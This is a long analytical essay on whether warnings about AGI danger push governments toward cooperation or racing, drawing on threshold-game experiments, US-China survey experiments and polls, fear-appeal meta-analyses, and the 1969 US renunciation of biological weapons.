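When the threshold is known, a player who withholds the last chip needed saves less than €1 and loses €15. The game is then a stag hunt, in which cooperating is safe for players who trust the others to cooperate. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so a selfish player leaves it to others to contribute. The ten players together would still gain €2 from each €1 chip, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the range is about 16 chips wide, and the results fit that closely.

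Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer version with 240 people at an Australian university. It followed the climate game's format of six players, $40 each and ten rounds. Groups whose contributions fell short of a threshold lost 90 per cent of what their members had left. When groups knew the threshold was $120, nine in ten succeeded. Other groups knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. They gave $101.40 per group on average, giving them a 42 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.

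Most of that drop is consistent with full cooperation. The researchers calculated that a perfectly cooperative group facing that range would have given $106.67 and accepted a 56 per cent chance of disaster, because complete safety would have cost everything the players had. Purely selfish players would have given $11.42. The actual groups came close to the best joint plan, so even under vague danger they cooperated far more than selfish players would have. The 2014 game is better evidence of a collapse in cooperation, because the best joint plan there was to buy every chip.

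Some groups in the Australian experiment learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Learning the wider range did not help, but learning the narrower one raised average contributions to $124.20 and the chance of avoiding disaster to 61 per cent. With ten groups per condition, the improvement over 42 per cent could be luck. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range reached the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, just $22 per player. Most aimed for the middle of the range, where the chance of disaster was still one in two.

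The danger point of AGI is at least as hard to find. Nobody can say which level of capability, or which training run, would produce a system that its makers could not control, and some experts doubt that such a point exists. A government deciding whether to allow one more step can therefore reason that this step probably isn't the fatal one, and its rival can reason the same way about the next. Warnings such as the 2023 statement on extinction describe the size of the loss, which was not what made cooperation collapse in these games. Research that located the danger point might do more for an agreement than another description of how bad the outcome would be, although the experiments suggest that the estimate would have to be quite precise.

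In theory, a larger loss could solve this problem. In the game with a range of 100 chips, a loss of more than €95 instead of €15 would make the extra €1 chip worth buying even for a selfish player. A catastrophe as large as extinction could therefore make restraint worthwhile even though nobody knows where the threshold is. Experimenters can't easily test this, because they can't take more from players than they gave them. The prospect of such a loss would also restrain only a government that believes each step adds a real amount of risk.

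A vague danger also seems to encourage more cooperation than none. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players facing an uncertain threshold contributed more than players facing only gradual damage. But players facing the uncertain threshold tended to pledge less than they had proposed for the group, and then to contribute less than they had pledged. A summit declaration about the dangers of AI could likewise be sincere and still be followed by less action than it promised.

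### Adding a rival and a prize

The players in these games were mostly students, and the Australians earned only $20.15 on average, half of it for turning up. The small stakes may matter less than one might expect. Pairs of contestants on an American television show chose whether to cooperate, often with thousands of dollars at stake, and the amount made no significant difference to their choices.

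A bigger problem is that the climate games have no winner. A free rider can at most keep his €40. He can't use it to dominate the other five players permanently, and they have no reason to fear him. Someone who defects first in a race to AGI might gain that kind of power, so these games leave out the main attraction of racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reintroduces a rival and a prize. Its 338 online participants played companies competing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The company that got furthest won a bonus of 100 points. But a winner that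 had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings, and this risk rose with its share of unsafe rounds.

The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 60 per cent for some pairs and 90 per cent for others. They had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful, but found no detectable difference. Their theoretical model favours starting safe at 90 per cent and starting unsafe at 60, so by that model players had reason to respond to the difference in risk. A third set of pairs, added later with a maximum of 10 per cent, seems to have played unsafe more often, though that difference was not statistically reliable after the first round.

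In Milinski's game, raising the risk from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of groups that succeeded from one in ten to half. Comparing this with the AI race result does not show that competition makes people ignore danger, because the two games differ in too many ways. In particular, a reckless company in the AI race could ruin itself but not its rival, so the experiment tests a warning that AI may hurt whoever builds it carelessly, which is weaker than the warning that it may hurt everybody.

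The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the level of risk did. When two companies were tied and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the other company had just chosen it. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their main prediction had failed, and they caution that it may not be causal. If governments behave at all like these players, a report that the other side is neglecting safety will influence them more than a higher estimate of the danger.

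## What survey experiments and polls show about AI and the race with China

The laboratory games did not involve China. Researchers can ask about China directly in a survey, but respondents have no partner whose next move affects them. If labels work in games mainly by changing what players expect of each other, a survey won't capture most of that effect. It can show only whether a message changes what people want their government to do.

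A survey experiment can show what effect a message had. In a poll, everyone gets the same question, so the results show how people respond to that wording but not what would change their minds.

### The 2018 experiment on an arms race

The most direct test of race messages took place in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter of the respondents, the control group, then went straight to the questions. The others read one of three short articles:

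- The stay-ahead article said that some military and industry leaders wanted much more spending on AI to keep ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk article warned that both countries might deploy military AI that they could not understand or control, and that an accident could escalate quickly and involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who thought national competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
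- The common-humanity article gave the same warning in the same words, but quoted Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but he also thought that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The table shows the percentages who agreed and disagreed, calculated from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. The rest were neutral or didn't know.

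| Article | Invest in military AI: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control group) | 49 | 14 | 49 | 16 |
| Stay ahead | 48 | 17 | 46 | 19 |
| War risk | 46 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Common humanity | 50 | 13 | 51 | 15 |

Only the war-risk article had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment, where agreement fell by three points and disagreement rose by six. Support for cooperation hardly changed. The common-humanity and stay-ahead articles made no reliable difference to either answer.

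### What the 27 per cent measures

Zhang and Dafoe write that the war-risk article decreased agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This is the fall in an average score, not the share of supporters who changed their minds. Strong agreement counted as 2, strong disagreement as −2, and people who didn't know received the overall average. Recalculating from the published answers gives an average of about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the war-risk group. The difference, roughly a sixth of a point, is 27 per cent of the control group's score but only 4 per cent of the scale's full range. If the same answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the reported decrease would have been about 5 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe's summary uses the word "slightly", which describes the decrease better.

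By a rough calculation, each comparison had a margin of error of about 0.14 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed other effects a little smaller than the one it found. The war-risk article, for example, may have slightly raised support for cooperation. The one effect the experiment did find could be due to chance, because it was modest and was one of six comparisons (three articles, each tested on two statements).

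The articles contained the same warning and differed only in the quotation at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond to danger but not to appeals to humanity. Musk blamed competition between nations, while Hawking blamed AI more generally and then offered some reassurance. Readers may have turned against the race only when they heard that the race itself was the danger, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled the warning. Neither article was about AGI, and neither included the claim that the race would have no winner, so the experiment did not test the strongest shared-threat message.

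The shared opening is a bigger limitation. The control group also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only what each article added to that message. The opening had already covered much of the stay-ahead article's content, which may be why that article had no effect. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of a race could itself make people more willing to race. To test that, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed another group that read nothing about a race.

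Many respondents saw no conflict between cooperating with China and investing more in military AI. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between the answers, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other. Even in the war-risk group, the correlation was just −0.12, according to the Center's *Appendix C*. The U.S.-China chapter also says that 29 per cent of those who supported cooperation favoured military investment. That looks too low, since the two answers were nearly unrelated and about half of all respondents favoured investment. The figure may really be a share of everyone surveyed.

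A person may reasonably support both policies because they want to negotiate from strength. But some respondents probably hadn't considered that an American buildup could make China less willing to cooperate. Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing op-eds or videos that explain this. Both statements in their experiment included a downside, but neither included the possibility that choosing one policy might rule out the other.

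### Experiments since 2018

Later experiments on AI coverage suggest that longer messages can have larger effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) compared two messages, each only a sentence long: a hopeful one about "social progress" and a frightening "Pandora's box" one that mentioned the possible end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent after the hopeful message, 55 per cent after the frightening one and 58 per cent with neither.

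In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans took part in a test of mock news articles of about 400 words. An article about AI's risks lowered support for its development by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while one about its benefits raised support by 0.24 points. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation, and the benefit article did not reduce it. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which may have made the effects larger. A more important limitation for governments is that the articles dealt with jobs, health care, education and surveillance at home, and someone who thinks worse of AI after reading them may still want their own country to have it before China does.

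Two small American experiments in 2026 addressed the subject more directly. In one, 39 people considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence, and most decided they would trust nobody. In the other, 40 people played a US president deciding whether to attack China pre-emptively after a breakthrough in AI. Neither experiment produced a significant change in attitudes to international cooperation.

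These null results are very weak evidence. An experiment with two groups of 20 people is likely to detect only a huge effect, around 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). The war-risk article's effect in 2018 was about 0.15 standard deviations, which would take around 700 people per group to detect reliably. Agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI also had little room to rise, because it already averaged more than 6 out of 7.

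The attack scenario is a reason to be careful with such high scores. Ninety per cent of the conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20 per cent of the liberals, yet the two groups favoured cooperation about equally. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that a person can like the idea of a joint project and still choose force in a crisis.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot with 42 people, measured how likely they thought cooperation was, not whether they supported it. People who considered an AI-driven conflict put the chance of a robust mutual pause by the United States and China at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent without the scenario. For a jointly monitored international project, the estimate rose from 13 to 20 per cent. Such expectations can determine whether players cooperate in a stag hunt, so the pilot would be worth repeating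 with far more people, including some who advise governments.

No large experiment on race messages seems to have followed the one in 2018. In the largest recent experiment on AI policy, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and set rules either nationally or internationally. Varying these features at random, a method called a conjoint experiment, made it possible to estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

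Across the seven countries, putting safety ahead of innovation made the largest difference, about 12 percentage points, though the preference for safety was not statistically significant in China. Respondents overall also preferred international to national regulation, but by only about 3 points. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Majorities in Brazil or Germany may therefore welcome global rules, but that is little evidence of what the two leading powers would accept.

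The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. International rules were more popular for warfare than for the other uses, which suggests that people may favour them more when a danger crosses borders. A warning that AGI endangers every country might therefore increase support for such rules, but the experiment did not include a warning about AGI.

### How question wording produces opposite headlines

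Recent polls seem to disagree about whether Americans want to win the race, but they can both be right because the pollsters asked about different choices. The research organisation RAND published its results as *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). The polling firm Change Research titled its results *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

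In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. The question mentioned no trade-off, and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. In April 2026, Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters, and a majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if the lead might pass to China.

The Pew and RAND polls on US leadership agree fairly well, although their figures of 43 and 72 per cent look far apart. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 43 per cent of Americans considered US leadership extremely or very important. Another 34 per cent chose "somewhat important", bringing the total to 77 per cent, which is close to RAND's 72. Similarly, about 45 per cent of RAND's respondents gave a rating of 9 or 10, which is close to Pew's 43. Whether a majority of Americans consider US leadership important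 therefore depends on how highly they must rate it to be counted.

The wording of the answer choices can also affect what a majority seems to have endorsed. TIME reported a June 2024 poll of 1,040 people by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours a more cautious path. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the poll described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a respondent who cared only about beating America's enemies could have chosen it.

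In the same poll, half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests. Only 23 per cent wanted the United States to build such AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. This is good evidence that the public doesn't want an all-out race. But the more popular option assumes that the United States is ahead and can impose restraint on everyone else, so it is close to the hybrid framing rather than a mutual agreement.

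| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important US leadership is, with no cost mentioned | 72% rated it 6 or more out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important US leadership is, with no cost mentioned | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
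| TIME, June 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from adversaries, or speed | 75% of each party chose care |
| TIME, June 2024 | Using the US lead to restrain every country, or to outpace China | 50% to 23% |

Poll sponsors often have an interest in the answer. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members worry about AI taking their work, sponsored the survey in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). The result could still be right, and it fits with Change Research's. But comparing the popularity of two goals doesn't show which one a voter would give up for the other.

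Change Research did force a choice, so its result is more informative. Still, the choice was about domestic rules, which voters may want in order to protect jobs, children or privacy. Voters with those concerns might accept a Chinese lead in today's AI but not in AGI. The firm also found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's development. According to Swartz, voters want both safety and the lead, and most choose safety when they can't have both. Similarly, many people in the 2018 experiment supported both arming and cooperating.

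None of these polls measured whether Americans would slow down if China verifiably did the same, which is the most useful thing to know for an agreement on AGI. A voter could reject a one-sided slowdown and accept a mutual one, as the payoff models predict. A poll that offers only American rules would count that voter as favoring a race.

### What each public thinks of the other side

In Pew's survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, only 12 per cent thought the reverse, and a third weren't sure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a June 2026 poll by the consultancy Public First, in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead. Warnings that a rival may reach AGI first will therefore sound plausible to many people, whether or not they are accurate. The public's impression isn't reliable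 evidence of which country leads, but a government that tried to slow AI development would have to deal with it.

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's least, with tech firms, research institutes and the European Union in between. People who supported international cooperation, or thought AI would benefit society, trusted all of these actors more, including the rival government. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits and collaboration might therefore narrow the gap in trust. That is possible, but the surveys show only a correlation, and people who are already trusting may be more inclined to support cooperation.

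Chinese opinion about the danger is less well documented. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often become influential. Nearly 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Only 17 per cent worried that AI could threaten the human race, and AI ranked last among possible causes of human extinction. Forty-three per cent opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, while 35 per cent supported one.

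These students wanted cooperation without accepting the extinction warning, so an appeal for joint safety work might not need to begin with extinction. The wording of the question affected the results here too. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, without nuclear war or pandemics on the list, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes.

The students may not have been entirely candid. They had to submit their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and their answers on regulation and on cooperation with the United States matched their government's position. They also came from two elite universities, so they don't represent the country. Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's broader Chinese sample preferred national regulation, which suggests that support for talking to the United States may not extend to accepting international rules.

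### From the public to officials

Public opinion limits what elected leaders can comfortably do, especially the opinion of people who might vote for them. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. The figure was 56 per cent among people over 65 and 26 per cent among adults under 30. A Republican president could reasonably think that his supporters wanted him to stay ahead. But Change Research found that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when the lead was at stake.

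Officials may also think differently from the average voter. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs with all other respondents. This elite group was less inclined to prioritize safety over innovation, but its views on international rules did not differ significantly. Government advisers tend to resemble this group more than they do the general public, although few of its members had ever had to make a decision about national security.

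*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) studied economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of AI in American policy debates. Its analysis suggested that public discussion drew federal policymakers' attention to AI in general, but that public discussion of ethics had no special influence on their attention to ethics. If warnings about AGI work the same way, a public campaign might make policymakers take AI more seriously without making them more interested in restraint.

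Some people in Washington think that mentioning China works better than anything else for getting things done. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who described this as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark reflects one observer's experience.

The one large experiment on policymakers gives that claim little support. In late 2021, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Each email contained a story, expert information or background on the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

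Stories attracted at least as much interest as expert information. A story about, for instance, competition with China or a man's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error increased engagement by 30 per cent, according to the researchers' account reproduced in the Living Library. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that arguments about competitiveness resonated, but ethical harms were just as engaging, regardless of party.

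State legislators don't control export rules or negotiate with Beijing, and in 2021 few of them probably had a settled opinion on AI. National officials might react more strongly to a warning about China, because dealing with China is part of their job. Clicking on a story also doesn't show how a legislator would vote. A legislator might open a story about Chinese competition because he wants to beat China, or because he is worried about where the competition will lead.

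## When fear leads to action and when it leads to denial or arming

A legislator who reads that AGI could kill everybody might start drafting a bill, avoid thinking about it, or decide that the people warning him are cranks. Psychologists have studied reactions like these since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, driving and disease. They tested individuals, not governments, but their work suggests that whether a frightening message is likely to lead to action depends largely on whether the audience sees a remedy it believes in.

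### How the model works

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals fail. A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing the harm they will face if they ignore its advice.

In the model, people first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they do nothing, according to Columbia University's *The Extended Parallel Process Model*. If it seems large, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. People can believe one without the other. A smoker, for example, may be sure that quitting would protect his lungs but equally sure that he can't quit.

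People who see a large threat act on the danger if they also see a workable response. Otherwise they manage their fear instead. They distance themselves emotionally from the risk or deny it, according to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*. They may also become hostile toward whoever is warning them. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified this reaction in 1953, along with inattention and a tendency to forget the message or play down the threat.

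Under this model, campaigners risk making people reject the message more firmly if they further frighten those who have already decided that nothing can be done. The 2023 statement on extinction may have had this problem, because it named no response. Hendrycks's point about nuclear cooperation was a claim about efficacy, but it appeared in the press release, and many people will have seen only the statement itself.

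### What the health studies found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, provides the largest body of evidence. It combines results from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommendation. This means the average person who saw the message ended up closer to its advice than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The table shows how the effect varied.

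| Fear appeals | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a single action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |

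Messages that told people the response would work, or that they could manage it, had about twice the effect of messages that said neither, though the latter still helped. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average, which counts against Witte's prediction that some would.

That result is less reassuring for AGI than it looks, because the researchers recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, not whether the audience believed anything could be done. A smoker who reads that cigarettes kill already knows that quitting would help, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it, but someone who reads that superintelligence may kill everybody has no such remedy in mind.

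The average also combines very different results. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, included in the meta-analysis, a more frightening message had no effect on the intentions of the 277 people in the low-efficacy condition, but had an effect of 0.81 among the 278 people in the high-efficacy condition. A few experiments without an efficacy statement found harm, but they had only 20 or 30 people, so those results could easily be due to chance.

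In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although the estimate is imprecise. Messages that stressed only the severity of a harm changed people's attitudes and intentions but did not reliably change their behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk changed all three. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be, so a campaigner probably gains more by explaining why it is a real possibility than by describing it more vividly.

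Hardly any of these studies concerned a danger to a country. One that did, by Powell in 1965, compared threats to the listener, to his family and to the nation. The threat to the family had a large effect and the threat to the nation had almost none. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so this is very weak evidence.

### The dispute over fear appeals

Some researchers think these studies can't show that fear appeals work at all. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, not what they said they would do. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The same researchers and two colleagues went further in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), concluding that the evidence does not support positive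 effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín was also one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, so two teams have largely been defending their own earlier findings.

Both teams agree that efficacy helps, but they disagree about how much a frightening message achieves without it. Few studies measure behaviour, so this is hard to settle. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

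The model's explanation is also less well tested than its prediction. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis included a measure of how afraid people felt. Efficacy statements might help simply because people are more willing to follow advice when they know what it is and why it should work.

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because one person can do almost nothing about it. In 2009 Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole studied how people in Britain reacted to climate images. Frightening images attracted attention but were generally poor at getting people personally involved. The images that made the problem seem most important also tended to make people feel they could do little about it. More modest images connected to everyday life were more engaging. But a citizen who feels helpless about the climate may still vote for a party that promises to deal with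 it, so personal involvement is an incomplete measure of what a warning achieves.

### Tests of warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people rated the danger higher after reading warnings of extinction. If such warnings made people defensive, one might expect the rating to stay the same or fall. In three experiments during 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, or saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

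The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. These were immediate reactions to a few headlines, and people can accept a danger when they read about it but stop thinking about it within a week.

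The experiments mainly tested the complaint that such warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this complaint, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction. Ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of ten in the second experiment, which was close to statistically significant, but did not fall in the third. People worried more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

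Hoes and Gilardi did not vary whether the headlines offered a remedy. Their results therefore bear on the first step of Witte's model, in which people judge the threat, and leave the second step untested for AI.

Campaigners have studied more directly what makes people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper argues for building public pressure to regulate AI, so they have an interest in finding a message that mobilizes people. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling.

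Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows which messages people prefer over others. It can't show whether a losing message would have moved anyone compared with no message at all, and nobody in the test had to sign a petition or call a representative. The extinction message's last place is still bad news for anyone who hopes to build a mass movement on that fear. The result is less relevant to a scientist briefing a minister, because the scientist's warning doesn't have to compete with a message about jobs in the same way.

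Drawing on terror management theory, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. The wider evidence offers little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions and found support for none, and many of the health messages that worked mentioned death explicitly. A more ordinary explanation is that respondents thought extinction unlikely, in which case they would not have completed the first step of Witte's model.

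They propose campaigning on everyday harms and then steering the pressure towards rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They concede that such a campaign could get no further than parental controls for chatbots. Even if it succeeded, the rules would be domestic, and a country could require audits of every model while still racing with China.

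Not everyone who dismisses a warning is in denial. The *Nature* editorial called stories about existential risk "fearmongering", according to *Big bang, low bar*, and a listener managing his own fear might use the same word. But the editors also argued that present harms deserved the attention more. Someone who rejects a warning because the evidence seems weak is making a judgement about the threat, and an efficacy statement would not change it. A campaigner who mistakes this disagreement for denial will offer a remedy to people who first need to be persuaded that the threat is serious.

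### From persons to governments

The experiments tested individuals deciding for themselves, so applying the model to governments is an inference. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested in 1983 that officials are subject to the same pressures. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, his article on nuclear winter, he wrote that most people deny the danger of nuclear war because "there seems nothing we can do about it", and that "even policymakers must feel this temptation from time to time."

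Sagan thought officials had another reason to doubt that nuclear war could end civilization. Such a finding might look like a "retroactive rebuke" to everyone responsible for the arms race. A leader who has promised voters that his country will win the race to AGI has a similar reason to doubt that the race could be fatal. But Sagan was guessing at what officials felt, in an article that urged them to give up most of their weapons.

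The same passage describes a reaction outside the scope of the health studies. Sagan wrote that some people thought it unwise to frighten the public with talk of doomsday, because they believed nuclear weapons were needed to keep the peace. They may have feared nuclear war as much as he did, but they saw the weapons as the way to prevent it.

A government frightened of AGI can also arm, which here means racing to have the most powerful systems itself. In Witte's terms, the government is acting on the danger rather than denying or avoiding it, and it has picked the response that looks more likely to work. Arming has an advantage on both parts of efficacy, because a government can start on its own, with money and companies it already has, and can see results within a year. An agreement works only if the rival keeps it, so no government can be sure of carrying it out, and if it succeeded, the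 result would be that a catastrophe did not happen.

The effect of a warning depends heavily on which danger it describes. Arming is a plausible response to the danger that a rival will get ahead, but a poor one to the danger that nobody can control the technology. Officials who hear only that AGI is extremely dangerous may focus on the danger they have a remedy for. A warning that raises alarm without offering a believable way for states to stop together could therefore encourage them to race, even if the sender wanted the opposite.

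Persuading officials that no country could control a superintelligence would remove the appeal of arming, but it would not produce an agreement. Officials who accepted that argument and still thought a treaty hopeless would face a large threat with no workable response, and the model predicts denial in that situation.

The one relevant experiment gives this inference little support. Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk article proposed no remedy, yet it made readers slightly less willing to invest in military AI. The article blamed the arms race, which may have made arming look like a poor response. The readers were also members of the public, who, unlike governments, don't have to deal with rival states.

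### Whether officials react like patients

There are good reasons to think officials would react differently. Thinking about disasters is part of their job, and they have staff who will keep a problem on the agenda even when a minister would rather forget it. An official who ignores a warning may also be blamed if it comes true. Officials usually have more power to act than members of the public, so the same warning should leave them feeling less helpless. And departments argue before a government decides, so one person's denial need not become policy.

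These arguments rest on how governments are organised, and there is little direct evidence for or against them. Surveys such as *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* record officials' opinions about AI but don't test how they react to a frightening message. The experiment with American state legislators measured clicks on an email. Departments can also all miss the same problem, particularly when they have all committed budgets to the same programme.

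A deeper objection is that fear may not be needed to explain any of this. In a stag hunt, even a calm government races unless it is confident enough that its rival will hold back. That confidence is much the same as the efficacy of restraint. A frightened government and a calculating one would both arm if they heard a warning and saw no credible agreement, so an observer can't tell from the arming alone which kind of government it was.

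Historians might be able to tell from a government's records whether it was calculating or managing its fear. A calculating government should still believe in the danger while it races, and its internal papers should contain the same estimates of catastrophe as before. A government managing its fear should come to think the danger smaller after concluding that nothing can be done, even though it has learned nothing new about the technology. Historians can look for that pattern in older cases, but the papers on AGI are still closed.

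The difference affects what a sender should do. If officials are managing their fear, a calmer message with a clear first step might be enough to return their attention to the problem. If they are calculating, reassurance won't help unless it is true. A smoker may believe a leaflet that says a helpline works, but a president will ask his intelligence agencies whether they could detect a hidden training run in China. If they say no, a sentence about the power of cooperation is unlikely to change his mind.

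## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and the argument from uncontrollability

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living organisms such as anthrax bacteria to cause disease. His public statement sounds much like a warning about superintelligence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He did not ask any other country to go first. The government has since declassified many of the secret papers from the preceding months, so historians can compare what officials told the public with what they told each other.

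### The 1969 review

The review began on 30 April 1969, when Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate study of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of the government's policy to grow (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Scientists had been protesting for years. *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (Kramer 1966) described a letter to President Johnson against the use of chemical and biological weapons in Vietnam, where American forces were spraying crops with herbicides. The biologist Matthew Meselson and a Harvard colleague had collected more than 5,000 scientists' signatures for it.

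Nixon ordered the study on 28 May. The Pentagon was late contributing, and Kissinger extended the deadline to October, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Meanwhile, Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the American ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that his delegation would have difficulty without a settled position.

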